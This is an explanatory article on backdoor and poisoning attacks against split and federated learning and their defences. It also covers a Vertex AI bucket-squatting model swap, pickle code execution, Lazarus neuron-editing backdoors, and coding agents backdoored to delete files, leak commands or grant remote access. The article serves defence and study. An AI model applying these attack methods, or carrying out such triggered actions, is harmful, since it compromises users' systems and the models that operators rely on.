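SecureSplit runs on the server, which in each training round removes suspicious features before it trains on the rest. The difficulty is that the attacker keeps the added pattern small, so poisoned and clean features lie close together. When Dou and colleagues simply kept the half of the raw features nearest the centre, VILLAIN still succeeded 61% of the time. SecureSplit therefore transforms the features first:

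1. The server combines what the devices sent for each example into one long list of numbers.
2. It compresses each list to two numbers with UMAP, a method that keeps neighbours close together and discards much of the noise.
3. It expands the result to the original length with a polynomial transformation, which exaggerates the remaining differences.
4. It takes the median of every coordinate to find a centre, $\Lambda$.
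5. It finds the smallest radius $R$ around $\Lambda$ that contains at least half of the examples.
6. It widens the radius, keeps every example inside it and discards the others.

The widening is there because a radius that holds only half of the examples would throw away many clean ones. It follows the rule

$$R_{adp} = \left(1 + \frac{1}{\alpha + \sigma}\right)R$$

where $\sigma$ is the variance of the transformed features and $\alpha$ is a setting, 1.5 by default. If the features hardly vary, the radius grows by up to two-thirds. If the variance is 10, it grows by about 9%, on the theory that poisoned features spread the data out and a wide spread calls for caution.

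SecureSplit cut the VILLAIN attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 76% to 6%, and clean accuracy went from 84% to 85%. VFLIP, an earlier defence for the same setting, reduced the success rate to 17% but lowered clean accuracy to 76%. Across five attacks and four datasets, SecureSplit left success rates between 2% and 9%. Even a clean model sometimes predicts the attacker's target label by mistake, so the lowest of these rates may mean no working backdoor was left.

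In one of the five attacks, which was designed against SecureSplit, the attacker knew the centre and the radius and searched for the strongest pattern that would still fall within that radius of the centre. The attack succeeded 8% of the time when one of four devices was hostile and 14% when three of eight were, the highest rate against SecureSplit in the larger test.

The method works only if most of the training data is benign, because it computes both the centre and the radius from the majority. In vertical split learning, having mostly honest devices does not guarantee this, because every example passes through every device and a single hostile device could add its pattern to all the examples. Dou and colleagues argue that this would damage the model's accuracy and make the attacker easy to detect. Their argument is reasonable for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, but it assumes that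 the attacker will hold back. On CIFAR-10, they varied the poisoned share from 0.5% to 10% and found attack success rates below 10% throughout, but these shares are well below the 50% at which the method must fail.

SecureSplit does not use labels, so Dou and colleagues could also adapt it to the U-shaped variant, which is closer to the case of a fleet of cars that each hold whole pictures. With two hostile devices out of ten, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 94% without a defence and 4% with SecureSplit. In the same test, it was 32% with *SafeSplit*, which Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues (2025) designed to stop hostile clients.

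### Filtering class by class with ProtoGuard-SL

A single centre for all classes is a crude reference point, since the features of a stop sign and a speed-limit sign ought to differ. Shui, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoGuard-SL*, use the server's labels to compare each example with others of its own class:

1. For each class, the server takes the median of the features to get a prototype, a typical example of the class.
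2. It measures how similar each example is to every prototype. With ten classes, this gives ten numbers per example.
3. For each class, it takes the median of these lists as the normal pattern. A stop sign might typically be very similar to the stop-sign prototype, somewhat similar to the warning-sign one and unlike the rest.
4. It scores each example by its distance from the normal pattern of its class.
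5. It ranks the scores within each class and removes the examples that deviate most.

For an example with score $s_k$ in a class of $n$ examples, the ranking gives

$$p_k = \frac{(\text{number of examples in the class with a score of at least } s_k) + 1}{n + 1}$$

The server keeps the example if $p_k$ is above a threshold. In a class of 1,000 examples, $p_k$ is about 0.002 for the most unusual example and 1 for the most typical.

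Here are the published results of both defences against VILLAIN, each with one hostile device in four.

| Defence | Dataset | Attack success, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureSplit | CIFAR-10 | 76% → 6% | 84% → 85% |
| SecureSplit | MNIST | 92% → 2% | 97% → 96% |
| SecureSplit | CINIC-10 | 73% → 4% | 65% → 67% |
| SecureSplit | ImageNette | 77% → 6% | 71% → 74% |
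| ProtoGuard-SL | CIFAR-10 | 92% → 6% | 80% → 83% |
| ProtoGuard-SL | SVHN (house numbers) | 95% → 5% | 83% → 87% |
| ProtoGuard-SL | Bank Marketing (customer records) | 95% → 8% | 84% → 85% |

"Before" means under attack with no defence. The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because Shui and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data and used different training settings. The two papers also share an author, Zhihao Dou, so they are not fully independent evidence that filtering works.

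ProtoGuard-SL's default threshold is 0.5, and the formula implies that it discards about half of every class, whether or not there is an attack. Accuracy held up in these tests, but losing half the pictures of a rare sign would be a serious problem for a carmaker that has only a few. Setting the threshold to discard less does not work, as the results for VILLAIN on CIFAR-10 show.

| Threshold | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
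|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 68% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 83% |
| 0.7 | 5% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 57% |

Removing the most unusual 30% of each class fails even though only 5% of the data is poisoned, probably because VILLAIN poisons only the class it targets. Each class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so if the 5% refers to the whole dataset, about half of the target class is poisoned. Removing 30% of that class would leave many poisoned examples behind, while taking out half could remove nearly all of them.

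If this is right, most training data must be benign within every class, which is a much stricter requirement than a benign majority overall. An attacker with 6% or 7% of such a dataset could then outnumber the clean examples in one class and shift its prototype. Shui and colleagues justify the median by its robustness to "a small fraction" of poisoned features in each class, which does not cover a class where half the features are poisoned. They also report no attack designed to get past their filter, so the evaluation of ProtoGuard-SL was less demanding than that of SecureSplit.

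Both filters run on the server and protect an honest cloud from hostile devices. They do not protect against a cloud provider that wants to plant a backdoor, because the provider can choose not to run them.

### Attackers who only read the features

An attacker who reads the intercepted features without changing them can still use them to fool the model. In *Exploiting Edge Features for Transferable Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Machine Learning*, Rossolini, Brau and colleagues (2025) studied models that run partly on an edge device and partly in the cloud. Their attacker had no access to either part and only read the traffic between them. The attacker worked out the original shape of the features from the intercepted numbers and trained a proxy, a model that behaves much like the real one, then looked for small changes to an input that fooled the proxy. Such changes often fool the real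 model too, and Rossolini and colleagues found that training the proxy on intercepted features made this far more likely.

This is an evasion attack. Unlike a backdoor, it leaves the model unaltered and changes only the input or the features. The attacker has to search for an input that causes a mistake an honestly trained model already makes. Shabbir and colleagues nevertheless list both kinds of attack under "model manipulation attacks".

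The defences also differ. Filtering the training features would not stop Rossolini and colleagues' attacker because the training data were clean, and retraining the model on trusted data would not help because there is no planted behaviour to remove. Encrypting the connection stops this eavesdropper, but malware on the car could still copy the features before they are encrypted.

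## Backdoors in the model updates of federated learning

In federated learning, each car trains the whole network itself, so the carmaker receives only model updates and has no pictures or labels to inspect. Someone who controls a car can choose its training data, change the training procedure, or skip training and write any numbers into the update.

### Averaging and model replacement

The server usually combines updates by federated averaging. In each round it sends the current model, $G_t$, to $m$ devices picked at random from a total of $n$. Device $i$ trains this into a local model, $L_i$, and returns the difference. The server then computes

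$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(L_i - G_t)$$

where $\eta$, the global learning rate, sets how far the model moves in a round. If there are 100 devices, all of them take part and $\eta = 1$, the new model is the plain average of the 100 local models.

Averaging dilutes a backdoor. Suppose one parameter is at 0.50 and the attacker's backdoor needs it at 0.70. If one device sends an update of +0.20, the server divides it by 100 and the parameter moves to 0.502. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, described a way around this called model replacement, in which the attacker multiplies the update beforehand by as much as the server will divide it. To turn the shared model into a backdoored model $X$, the attacker sends

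$$\frac{n}{\eta}(X - G_t)$$

For this parameter, the update is +20. The server divides by 100, and the parameter becomes 0.70. The other 99 updates count too, but late in training they point in different directions and mostly cancel out, so the new model is close to $X$ in every parameter.

A cap on the size of each update blocks this. The size, or norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the server allows a maximum norm $S$, it shrinks any larger update $u$ to

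$$u' = u\cdot\min\left(1, \frac{S}{\lVert u\rVert}\right)$$

If the server clips each update to norm $S$ and averages the updates from 100 devices, one update can move the model by at most $S/100$ per round. Suppose $S = 1$ and the backdoored model is at distance 2 from the current one. Model replacement then needs an update of norm 200, but the server shrinks it to norm 1, so the model moves by only 0.01, or half a percent of the way. A single device would need at least 200 rounds to reach the backdoored model, while honest devices pulled the model back. Ten hostile devices could do it in 20.

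### The 2018 experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on CIFAR-10 with 100 devices, ten of which took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes, or were in front of a striped wall. These triggers are ordinary features of a scene, so nobody had to alter a picture to activate the backdoor. When one hostile device took part in one round, the attack success rate rose immediately to almost 100%, then declined gradually. Accuracy on other pictures did not change. When the attacker poisoned the device's training data but did not scale the update, a single round had no effect. The success rates come from 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three held-out pictures per trigger, so they are weak evidence of how well the backdoor would work on other green cars.

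The other experiment trained a model to predict the next word a person types, treating each of 83,293 Reddit users as a device. The attacker wanted the model to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", and achieved an average success rate of 50% by controlling 0.01% of the devices, about eight. To match this with data poisoning, the attacker would need 400 devices according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% of all devices, or about 2,000, according to its results.

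Backdoors introduced in the early rounds, when honest updates were large and consistent with one another, soon faded, but those introduced late in training lasted much longer. A later review of attack methods, *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026), calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic in practice than sending backdoored updates over many rounds.

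### Updates altered on the way to the server

Someone on the network path who can rewrite an honest car's update has the same power as the owner of a hostile car, because the server receives the same numbers either way. To prevent this, *Securing Federated Learning with Control-Flow Attestation* (2024) proposes a scheme in which each device signs its update and the server combines only updates whose signatures it has verified. Unlike TLS, the signature still protects the update when it passes through a roadside gateway or another relay. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) likewise notes that a server cannot change the messages it passes between users if the users sign them.

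An attacker could still resend an old update with a valid signature, so the signature should also cover the round number. *FAPL-DM-BC* (2025), a design for vehicle networks, uses timestamps to reject old and duplicate updates and records hashes in a blockchain. The server must also know which public key belongs to which car. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes a case in which a compromised certificate authority issued a certificate for Google to the Iranian government, which could then spy on traffic to Google within Iran. A carmaker can avoid relying on outside authorities by registering each car's key at the factory.

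A hostile car in the fleet also has a valid key, so it can sign an update that it has scaled up by a factor of 100. Authentication therefore does not prevent model replacement by a car in the fleet. It does stop one car from posing as many, and it lets the carmaker exclude any car identified as hostile.

The cloud could also cheat while combining the updates. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) requires the server to publish a proof that it applied the announced rule to every authenticated update in the round. Outsiders can check the proof without learning anything about individual updates, although the server sees them all. If the rule is plain averaging, a hostile car can still replace the model even when the server follows the rule.

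### How secure aggregation hides bad updates

An update can reveal something about the data used to compute it, so many systems use secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server and lets it see only their sum. In the usual method, summarised in *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026), each pair of devices agrees on a secret mask. Suppose one car's number is 3, another's is 5, and their mask is 40. The first sends 3 + 40 = 43 and the second sends 5 − 40 = −35. Each number is meaningless alone, but together they add up to the correct sum, 8. Real protocols do this for every parameter and can handle devices that drop out partway through.

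If the second car is hostile and replaces its 5 with 500, it sends 460. The server does not know the mask, so it cannot tell that 460 is more unusual than −35. The sum is now 503, and even if this seems suspicious, the server cannot tell which car caused it. The server also cannot shrink an update that it cannot read. A device could apply the cap before masking, but a hostile one would skip that step. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded that nobody could detect unusual updates under secure aggregation unless the protocol itself checked for them, which they called a difficult open problem.

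Researchers have since solved part of this problem. In *RoFL* (2021), each device attaches a zero-knowledge proof that its hidden update is below the cap, which reveals nothing else about the update. The server discards any update whose proof fails and marks the device as corrupt. *PINE* (2023) does a similar check in systems where each device splits its update among several servers. Neither method can compare one device's update with another's, which most filters need to do. In *Federated Learning Security*, Martinez del Rincon and Alouani describe the result as a trade-off between privacy and integrity.

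### Filtering out unusual updates

When the server can read the updates, it can try to remove suspicious ones before averaging. Krum (2017) adds up each update's distances to its nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the smallest total. FLAME (2022) groups updates that point in similar directions, drops those outside the main group, then limits the size of the rest and adds noise. According to *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026), FreqFed converts updates into frequencies, as audio compression does with sound, and groups them by their main components.

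All these methods assume that malicious updates look different from honest ones, but honest updates also differ from each other because devices collect different data. For example, cars in Norway and Arizona photograph different roads. Abacha, Teo and Wu (2026) report in *FedSurrogate* that the most comparable existing defence wrongly flagged 31% to 32% of honest devices when data varied between devices. Their own method kept this below 10% and the attack success rate below 2.1%. It also replaces a flagged update with a scaled-down copy of a similar one from a trusted device, so wrongly flagging an honest device does less harm. Filtering is harder for language models, since normal variation across billions of parameters can hide a malicious change. *FedLNS* (2026) therefore compares only the normalisation layers, a small part of the network that rescales the signals passing through it.

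An attacker who knows the filter can also train the backdoored model with a penalty for looking unusual. Bagdasaryan and colleagues called this constrain-and-scale, and it got past filters that compared the direction of each submitted model with that of the shared model. Krum made their attack easier because it selects one submitted model and discards the others. An attacker whose backdoored model is close to the current shared model has a good chance of replacing it without scaling.

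Taking the median of the updates instead of the average reduces the influence of extreme values but also discards much of what unusual devices have learned. With no attack, the word-prediction model reached 16.2% accuracy with the median and 19.3% with the average.

### Clipping, noise and the CRFL certificate

Servers often combine clipping, the cap already described, with random noise. They add the noise to the averaged update to obscure any small changes a hostile device can still make. Both steps come from differential privacy, a method for limiting what a model reveals about any one participant.

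Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping and added noise as defenses, with 1,000 devices per round. The attack still worked when 5% of the devices in a round were hostile, though it worked better for some backdoor sentences than for others. At the clipping limit used for much of the test, five of the ten backdoor sentences needed updates larger than the server allowed. Stricter limits and more noise could stop the attack completely, but they also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

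These measures make a backdoor harder to plant without guaranteeing anything about a particular prediction. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, turned them into a certificate. During training, the server clips the model's parameters and adds noise to them. When the finished model $G$ receives an input $x$, CRFL makes $M$ copies of the model, adds fresh noise $\varepsilon_k$ to each and takes a vote:

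$$h(x) = \mathrm{majority}\{f(x;\,G+\varepsilon_1),\,\ldots,\,f(x;\,G+\varepsilon_M)\}$$

Clipping keeps a poisoned training run from ending too far from a clean one. If the two final models are close enough, the noise swamps the difference between them and the vote comes out the same. From this, CRFL calculates a radius for each input. The prediction is certain not to change as long as the attacker's modification of the training data, $\Delta$, satisfies

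$$\lVert\Delta\rVert < \mathrm{RAD}(x)$$

The certified radius depends on the number of attackers, the share of their data they poisoned and the number of training rounds. It may cover a faint trigger but not a conspicuous one. The certificate guarantees only that the prediction will not change, not that it is correct. Another kind of certificate comes from models that train on separate data and vote, and it limits the number of altered samples rather than the size of the trigger.

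Larger radii require more noise. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested CRFL against an attack called F3BA. CRFL stopped the attack when it used enough noise for the radius to cover the whole trigger, but the model lost much of its accuracy.

### MIGO and slow attacks

An attacker can stay below a cap on update size by introducing a backdoor gradually. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Neves, 2025) presents MIGO, an attack that sends many small updates, each about as large as an honest one. The malicious device trains mostly on correctly labelled images and keeps its model within a limited distance of the shared model. It can estimate the size of honest updates from the change in the shared model between rounds, which every participant sees.

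Neves tested ten defences on CIFAR-10. For 300 rounds, three of the ten devices in each round were hostile. After that, all the devices behaved honestly. One backdoor made the model label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and another made it label all dogs as trucks. The figures below are attack success rates for six of the defences.

| Defence | Southwest planes, highest | Southwest planes, 600 rounds after the attack | Dogs, highest | Dogs, 600 rounds after the attack |
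|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 100.0% | 95.9% | 96.6% | 54.0% |
| Clipping and noise | 100.0% | 94.1% | 97.0% | 55.0% |
| Krum | 100.0% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 16.7% |
| FLAME | 99.0% | 94.6% | 88.6% | 13.1% |
| FreqFed | 99.0% | 73.4% | 92.2% | 14.4% |
| FLShield | 98.5% | 84.1% | 81.8% | 0.0% |

The plane backdoor lasted longer than the dog backdoor because honest devices had plenty of dog pictures to correct the model with, but few or no pictures of Southwest planes. The dog attack is also barely a backdoor in the usual sense, because a model that labels every dog a truck would do badly on a clean test that checked each class separately.

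Neves tested another backdoor, in which the attacker wanted the model to label dogs as cats and the honest devices had no pictures of dogs. Success rates were also high, but a model trained without pictures of dogs often labels them as cats anyway. Even when FreqFed blocked 3DFed, a rival attack, throughout training, the model still labelled about 66% of dogs as cats.

The filters caught many malicious updates but also rejected honest ones, which left fewer updates to correct the model. Even crude model replacement eventually worked against FreqFed. FreqFed removed every malicious update in 299 of the 300 rounds, but in the other round it accepted all three malicious updates and rejected every honest one. The success rate for the dog backdoor reached 89.4%.

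Assuming three hostile devices in every round favours the attacker, who would need to control a large part of the fleet to guarantee it. Neves also tested a single hostile device among 1,000, this time without any defence. The server selected it about 15 times over 1,000 rounds. The success rate rose each time and fell slightly between selections, and by the end of the attack the three backdoors worked 79% to 97% of the time.

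### Hammer and Anvil

*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang et al., 2025) explains failures like these by the distance $\delta$ between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Filters and caps work against large deviations but must let small ones through for the model to learn anything. Fine-tuning the shared model on a small set of trusted data can erase a backdoor that changed the model slightly, but erasing a large change would also damage the model's ordinary accuracy. An attacker facing only one of these defences can therefore choose a $\delta$ that the defence handles badly.

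To test this, Fenaux and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the server's rule, all its settings and every honest update before sending its own. Real attackers are unlikely to know that much, so a defence that withstands this one should also withstand weaker ones. The researchers trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 devices and counted how many had to be hostile to break each defence, first with the defence alone and then with added fine-tuning on 2,000 trusted images. They counted a defence as successful if it kept the attack success rate below 50%.

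| Defence | Hostile devices needed, alone | Hostile devices needed, with fine-tuning | Attack success rate with fine-tuning | Clean accuracy with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on update size | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |
| Krum | 1 | more than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| FLAME | 2 | more than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | more than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |

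Median of means averages the updates in random groups and takes the median of the group averages. Multi-Metrics scores each model by three measures of distance and keeps the 30% with the lowest scores. For defences that did not fail, the attack success rates are for eight hostile devices, the largest number tested. Fine-tuning alone failed against one hostile device, with an attack success rate of 87.5%.

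One device in 20 is 5% of the participants, the same share with which attackers had overcome clipping in 2018. For a carmaker with a million cars in training, 5% would be 50,000 attacker-controlled cars, although the attack in any one round depends on their share among the cars selected for that round.

Fenaux and colleagues call the three surviving combinations "undefeated", but that description depends on the 50% threshold. With Multi-Metrics and fine-tuning, the model still gave the attacker's label to more than a third of triggered pictures. Older attacks that did not adapt to the defence succeeded only 3% to 4% of the time against the same combination. Accuracy also fell to between 75% and 80%, compared with 83% for an undefended model under attack. When the devices' data varied more, the three combinations remained undefeated against eight hostile devices, with accuracies of 70% to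 74%.

The results support combining the two kinds of defence, but Fenaux and colleagues only conjecture that some combination can stop every attack. They did not test MIGO, and fine-tuning may do little against a backdoor triggered by Southwest planes if the trusted pictures include no such planes. A carmaker that uses secure aggregation would also struggle to use Krum, FLAME or Multi-Metrics, because they compare individual updates, which ordinary secure aggregation hides. The size cap is easy to combine with secure aggregation, but it failed against four hostile devices even with fine-tuning.

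### Cleaning at the edge and in the cloud

Small factory sensors and similar devices may be unable to retrain a model, and an unreliable connection may keep them from downloading a repaired one. A backdoor that reaches them could then stay for a long time. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Edge-Cloud Collaborative Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, from the Beijing Institute of Technology and Zhejiang University, respond by checking the data before they affect the shared model. In their design, clients pass data to edge nodes, which do the local training, and the cloud checks the results:

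1. Each edge node looks for suspicious samples early in training, since a network learns backdoored samples faster than clean ones.
2. It trains the model to do well on the remaining samples and badly on the suspicious ones, which breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's label.
3. It repairs the lost accuracy by self-distillation, in which earlier layers of the network learn to attend to the same parts of a picture as later layers.
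4. The cloud compares the direction of each update with the change in the shared model in the previous round and drops the outliers.
5. It compares the remaining updates with each other, keeps the majority group and averages it.
6. It repairs the combined model by self-distillation on a small set of clean data.

The tests used CIFAR-10 with ten nodes per round. Each cell shows the attack success rate followed by the clean accuracy. In the clean-label attack, the poisoned samples keep their correct labels.

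| Attack | No defence | Edge steps only | Cloud steps only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain-and-scale | 99.6%, 81.9% | 5.4%, 81.3% | 3.5%, 81.7% | 3.4%, 80.3% |
| Clean-label | 81.7%, 88.4% | 11.0%, 79.9% | not reported | 8.2%, 76.0% |

Against constrain-and-scale, the cloud steps alone did as well as the full defence, so the extra work at the edge had no visible benefit. It might matter more against clean-label attacks, but Yang and colleagues give no cloud-only result for those. Some of the figures are also hard to explain. The undefended model under the clean-label attack was six points more accurate than the model with no attack. Yang and colleagues also report an accuracy above 90% in the text that does not appear in their tables.

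Yang and colleagues assume that the edge nodes are honest and that only the data they receive may be poisoned. A car owner who controls the car's software could skip the cleaning and send any update, leaving only the cloud steps as a defense. The tests also did not include lost connections or late updates. The method spares the clients from retraining by giving the edge nodes more work, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the added distillation makes training much longer.

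## A model swapped during upload to Google's Vertex AI

A carmaker may train a clean model on its own machines, then upload it to a rented cloud service that takes pictures from the cars and sends back predictions. On 16 June 2026, *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) described a flaw that let an outsider with no access to the victim's account replace a model during its upload to Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running models. Hadad works at Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

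### A bucket with the wrong owner

The flaw was in the Vertex AI software development kit (SDK) for Python, the library that customers' programs use to communicate with the platform. To upload a model, the SDK copies the file to a bucket, a named storage space in Google's cloud. Google's software then reads the file from the bucket and later loads it into a container, an isolated program that answers requests.

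If the customer did not name a bucket, the SDK built a name from the customer's project ID and the data centre's region. Project IDs are often public, so anyone could work out the name. The SDK created a bucket with that name if none existed, but it never checked who owned an existing one.

Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, so whoever creates a name first keeps it. An attacker could create the expected bucket in their own account and open it to any Google Cloud user, a technique called bucket squatting. The victim's SDK would then find the bucket and upload the model to it. Encrypting the connection would not have helped, because the upload did go to Google's servers, and TLS does not check which customer owns the bucket.

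The attack worked only if the victim relied on the default bucket name and that bucket did not yet exist in the region, which is normal for a project that has not used Vertex AI there before.

### The 2.5 seconds before Google read the file

Owning the bucket gave the attacker a short time in which to replace the model. Hadad recorded the sequence in a demonstration.

| Time after the upload | Event |
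|---|---|
| 0 ms | The victim's SDK uploads a model file of 601 bytes |
| 804 ms | A program in the attacker's account detects the file |
| 1,433 ms | The program replaces it with a malicious file of 2,945 bytes |
| 2,460 ms | Google's software reads the replacement |

No person could react this quickly, but an automated program finished with about a second to spare. The test file was tiny. A language model can take up many gigabytes, and it is unclear whether an attacker could replace one in time.

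The victim saw nothing unusual and deployed the model. When the container loaded the file, the attacker's code ran and stole an access token, a temporary credential that the container used for other Google services. With this token, Unit 42 could list the names of the victim's database tables and read models from other deployments in the same Google-managed project, including a complete model with its trained weights.

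### Google's two fixes

Unit 42 reported the flaw to Google on 5 March 2026, after finding it in SDK versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0, which were then the latest. Google released a first fix on 31 March in version 1.144.0, which adds a random value to the bucket name so that an attacker cannot predict it. Version 1.148.0, released on 15 April, also checks that the bucket belongs to the customer. Unit 42 does not list versions 1.141 to 1.143 as affected, but they came out before the first fix and may well have had the same flaw.

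The Hacker News reports that Unit 42 saw no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. It also reports that neither Unit 42 nor Google's security bulletins listed a CVE number, the identifier that security tools use to look up known vulnerabilities. A company that relies on those tools could therefore miss an old copy of the SDK in a notebook, automated build job or training pipeline, and that copy stays vulnerable until somebody updates it. Hadad also advises customers to name their own bucket.

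This was the second flaw of its kind in Vertex AI that year. In February, Google had patched a flaw in Vertex AI Experiments, another part of the platform, where a predictable bucket name also allowed outsiders to steal or poison models.

### Malicious code and backdoored weights

Unit 42's replacement file contained executable code rather than a backdoor in the sense used so far. Many Python programs save models with pickle, a format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Those instructions can include any Python code, which runs as soon as a program loads the file and before the program can check what it has loaded. The attack needed no trigger, and the file did not have to contain a working model.

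A backdoor in a model's weights, which are numbers learned in training, contains no code. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares it to a conditional instruction the model has learned.

| | Malicious code in the file | Backdoor in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | When a program loads the file | When an input contains the trigger |
| Can directly change | Anything the loading program has access to | The model's output |
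| Blocked by a file format that stores only numbers | Yes | No |
| Found by | Searching the file for code | Testing for triggers or comparing with the original weights |

The swap could have delivered either, because Google's software read whatever file was in the bucket at that moment. A backdoor in the weights would have taken more preparation, since the replacement had to pass for the victim's own model. But the attacker's bucket received the genuine file, so an attacker could have kept a copy, let the first upload go through untouched, and replaced a later one with a backdoored version, though Unit 42 did not test this. A carmaker that retrains its sign classifier every few months would probably not be suspicious if a new model performed much like the previous one.

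Preparing the replacement might not take long either. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) presents Lazarus, a technique that plants a backdoor in a language model by editing fewer than ten rarely activated neurons, without retraining the model. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that an attacker would need permission to change the stored weights, which a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide. A squatted bucket would also give the attacker this permission.

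Lazarus also shows that a backdoor in the weights can lead to code execution. Microsoft demonstrated this on an AI agent, a language model whose surrounding software carries out the commands it writes. In one example, a change of date triggered the agent to write a command to download and run the attacker's code, and the software executed the command with the agent's permissions. A road-sign classifier cannot do this because it outputs only a label. But if a carmaker runs an agent, a file format that stores only numbers would not prevent this attack, because the backdoor is in the weights.

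### How model signing works

A signature could have exposed the swap whichever kind of file the attacker used. OpenSSF Model Signing, the industry's standard format, can use Sigstore, a free set of services for signing software. Sigstore spares the signer from having to guard a private key for years:

1. The carmaker's software computes a hash of every file in the model.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest.
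3. It creates a new pair of keys and proves the signer's identity by logging in to an existing account, which may belong to a person or to an automated build job.
4. Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to the public key for a few minutes.
5. The software signs the manifest with the private key and then discards the key.
6. Sigstore records the signature in a public log in which nobody can change or delete an entry unnoticed.
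7. The recipient recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. It then checks the signature, the certificate, the log entry and the signer's identity.

The log entry shows that the signer used the key while the certificate was valid. A company that does not want its signing activity in a public log can use its own long-lived key or certificate instead.

The signature covers the whole manifest, so it protects a model that is split over many files.

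OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its signing tool in April 2025. Adoption has been gradual. In November 2026, Microsoft was still developing signatures for models in Foundry, its AI platform, according to *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

### Where a check would have stopped the swap

If the carmaker had signed its model before calling the SDK, the uploaded file would have matched the manifest until the attacker replaced it 1,433 milliseconds after the upload, and the replacement would not have matched. Comparing file sizes would also have caught this swap, since the replacement was almost five times as large, but an attacker could make a backdoored model exactly the same size as the original.

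Checking the file in the bucket reveals the swap only if the replacement is there at the time. A carmaker that checked immediately after uploading would have found the genuine model. A check an hour later might also have missed the swap, because the attacker owned the bucket and could have restored the original after Google read the replacement.

The safe time to check the model is after Google's software has made its own copy, which the attacker can no longer change, and before the container loads it. Either Google's software or the container could run the check. With pickle files, the check has to finish before loading starts, because loading the file would run any malicious code in it. The carmaker controls this step only if it supplies its own container. In the demonstration, the victim used a ready-made one from Google, as many customers do.

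The recipient also has to check that the signature came from the expected signer. Anyone with an account can get a valid Sigstore certificate, so an attacker could sign the malicious file under their own name and put that signature in the bucket. A program that accepted any valid signature would load the file. A program that checks signatures only when they are present would also load it, because the attacker could delete the signature. The container therefore has to reject unsigned models and accept only those signed under the carmaker's identity, and it needs to get both rules from somewhere other than the bucket. The same applies to a car that downloads a model.

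Signing the model would not have prevented its theft, because the attacker's bucket would still have received a complete copy. The ownership check in version 1.148.0 prevents this.

### When the poisoned model is the one that gets signed

All of this depends on the carmaker signing a good model. If its pipeline collects a model from shared storage and then signs it, an attacker who replaces the file beforehand gets a genuine signature on the malicious version, and every later check will pass.

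The model may also have been poisoned before it was uploaded. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study published on 12 November, discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, often one that someone else will train further. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the Microsoft study, gives detailed measurements. The attacker it studies fine-tunes an open-weight model, publishes the result as an improved version and has no further control over it.

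Syros and colleagues planted backdoors in the 4-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, a family of open-weight models. The trigger was text that the agent came across while working, for example in a file. It made the agent delete the user's working files, leak every command the user typed, or give the attacker remote access. In software projects not used in training, these actions succeeded in 84% to 95% of triggered trials at the higher of two poisoning levels. Without the trigger, the agents almost never performed them.

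Planting the backdoor made the models worse at ordinary programming, so the researchers briefly trained them further on normal tasks. They tested both versions on two programming benchmarks.

| Model | TerminalBench-Lite score | SWE-bench Verified score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, clean | 31.0% | 42.9% | not applicable |
| 4B, backdoored | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| 4B, backdoored, after further training | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
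| 9B, clean | 40.9% | 54.3% | not applicable |
| 9B, backdoored | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| 9B, backdoored, after further training | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

The smaller backdoored model scored higher than the clean one on the first benchmark, so a user comparing scores might choose it. But the comparison favours the attacker because the clean model did not get the further training. Syros and colleagues write that this training recovers most or all of the lost performance, but the larger model's scores hardly changed. It came close to or passed the clean model only when they excluded tasks on which it ran out of time.

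The last column matters more to a defender. Further training on harmless tasks barely weakened the backdoor, so a carmaker that adapts a poisoned checkpoint to its own needs may well keep the backdoor. Testing the model in different software might not reveal it either. In one experiment, the researchers tied the backdoor to a tool that only one coding program offers. With that tool present, the attack succeeded 63% of the time on the smaller model and 95% on the larger, but it never succeeded without the tool.

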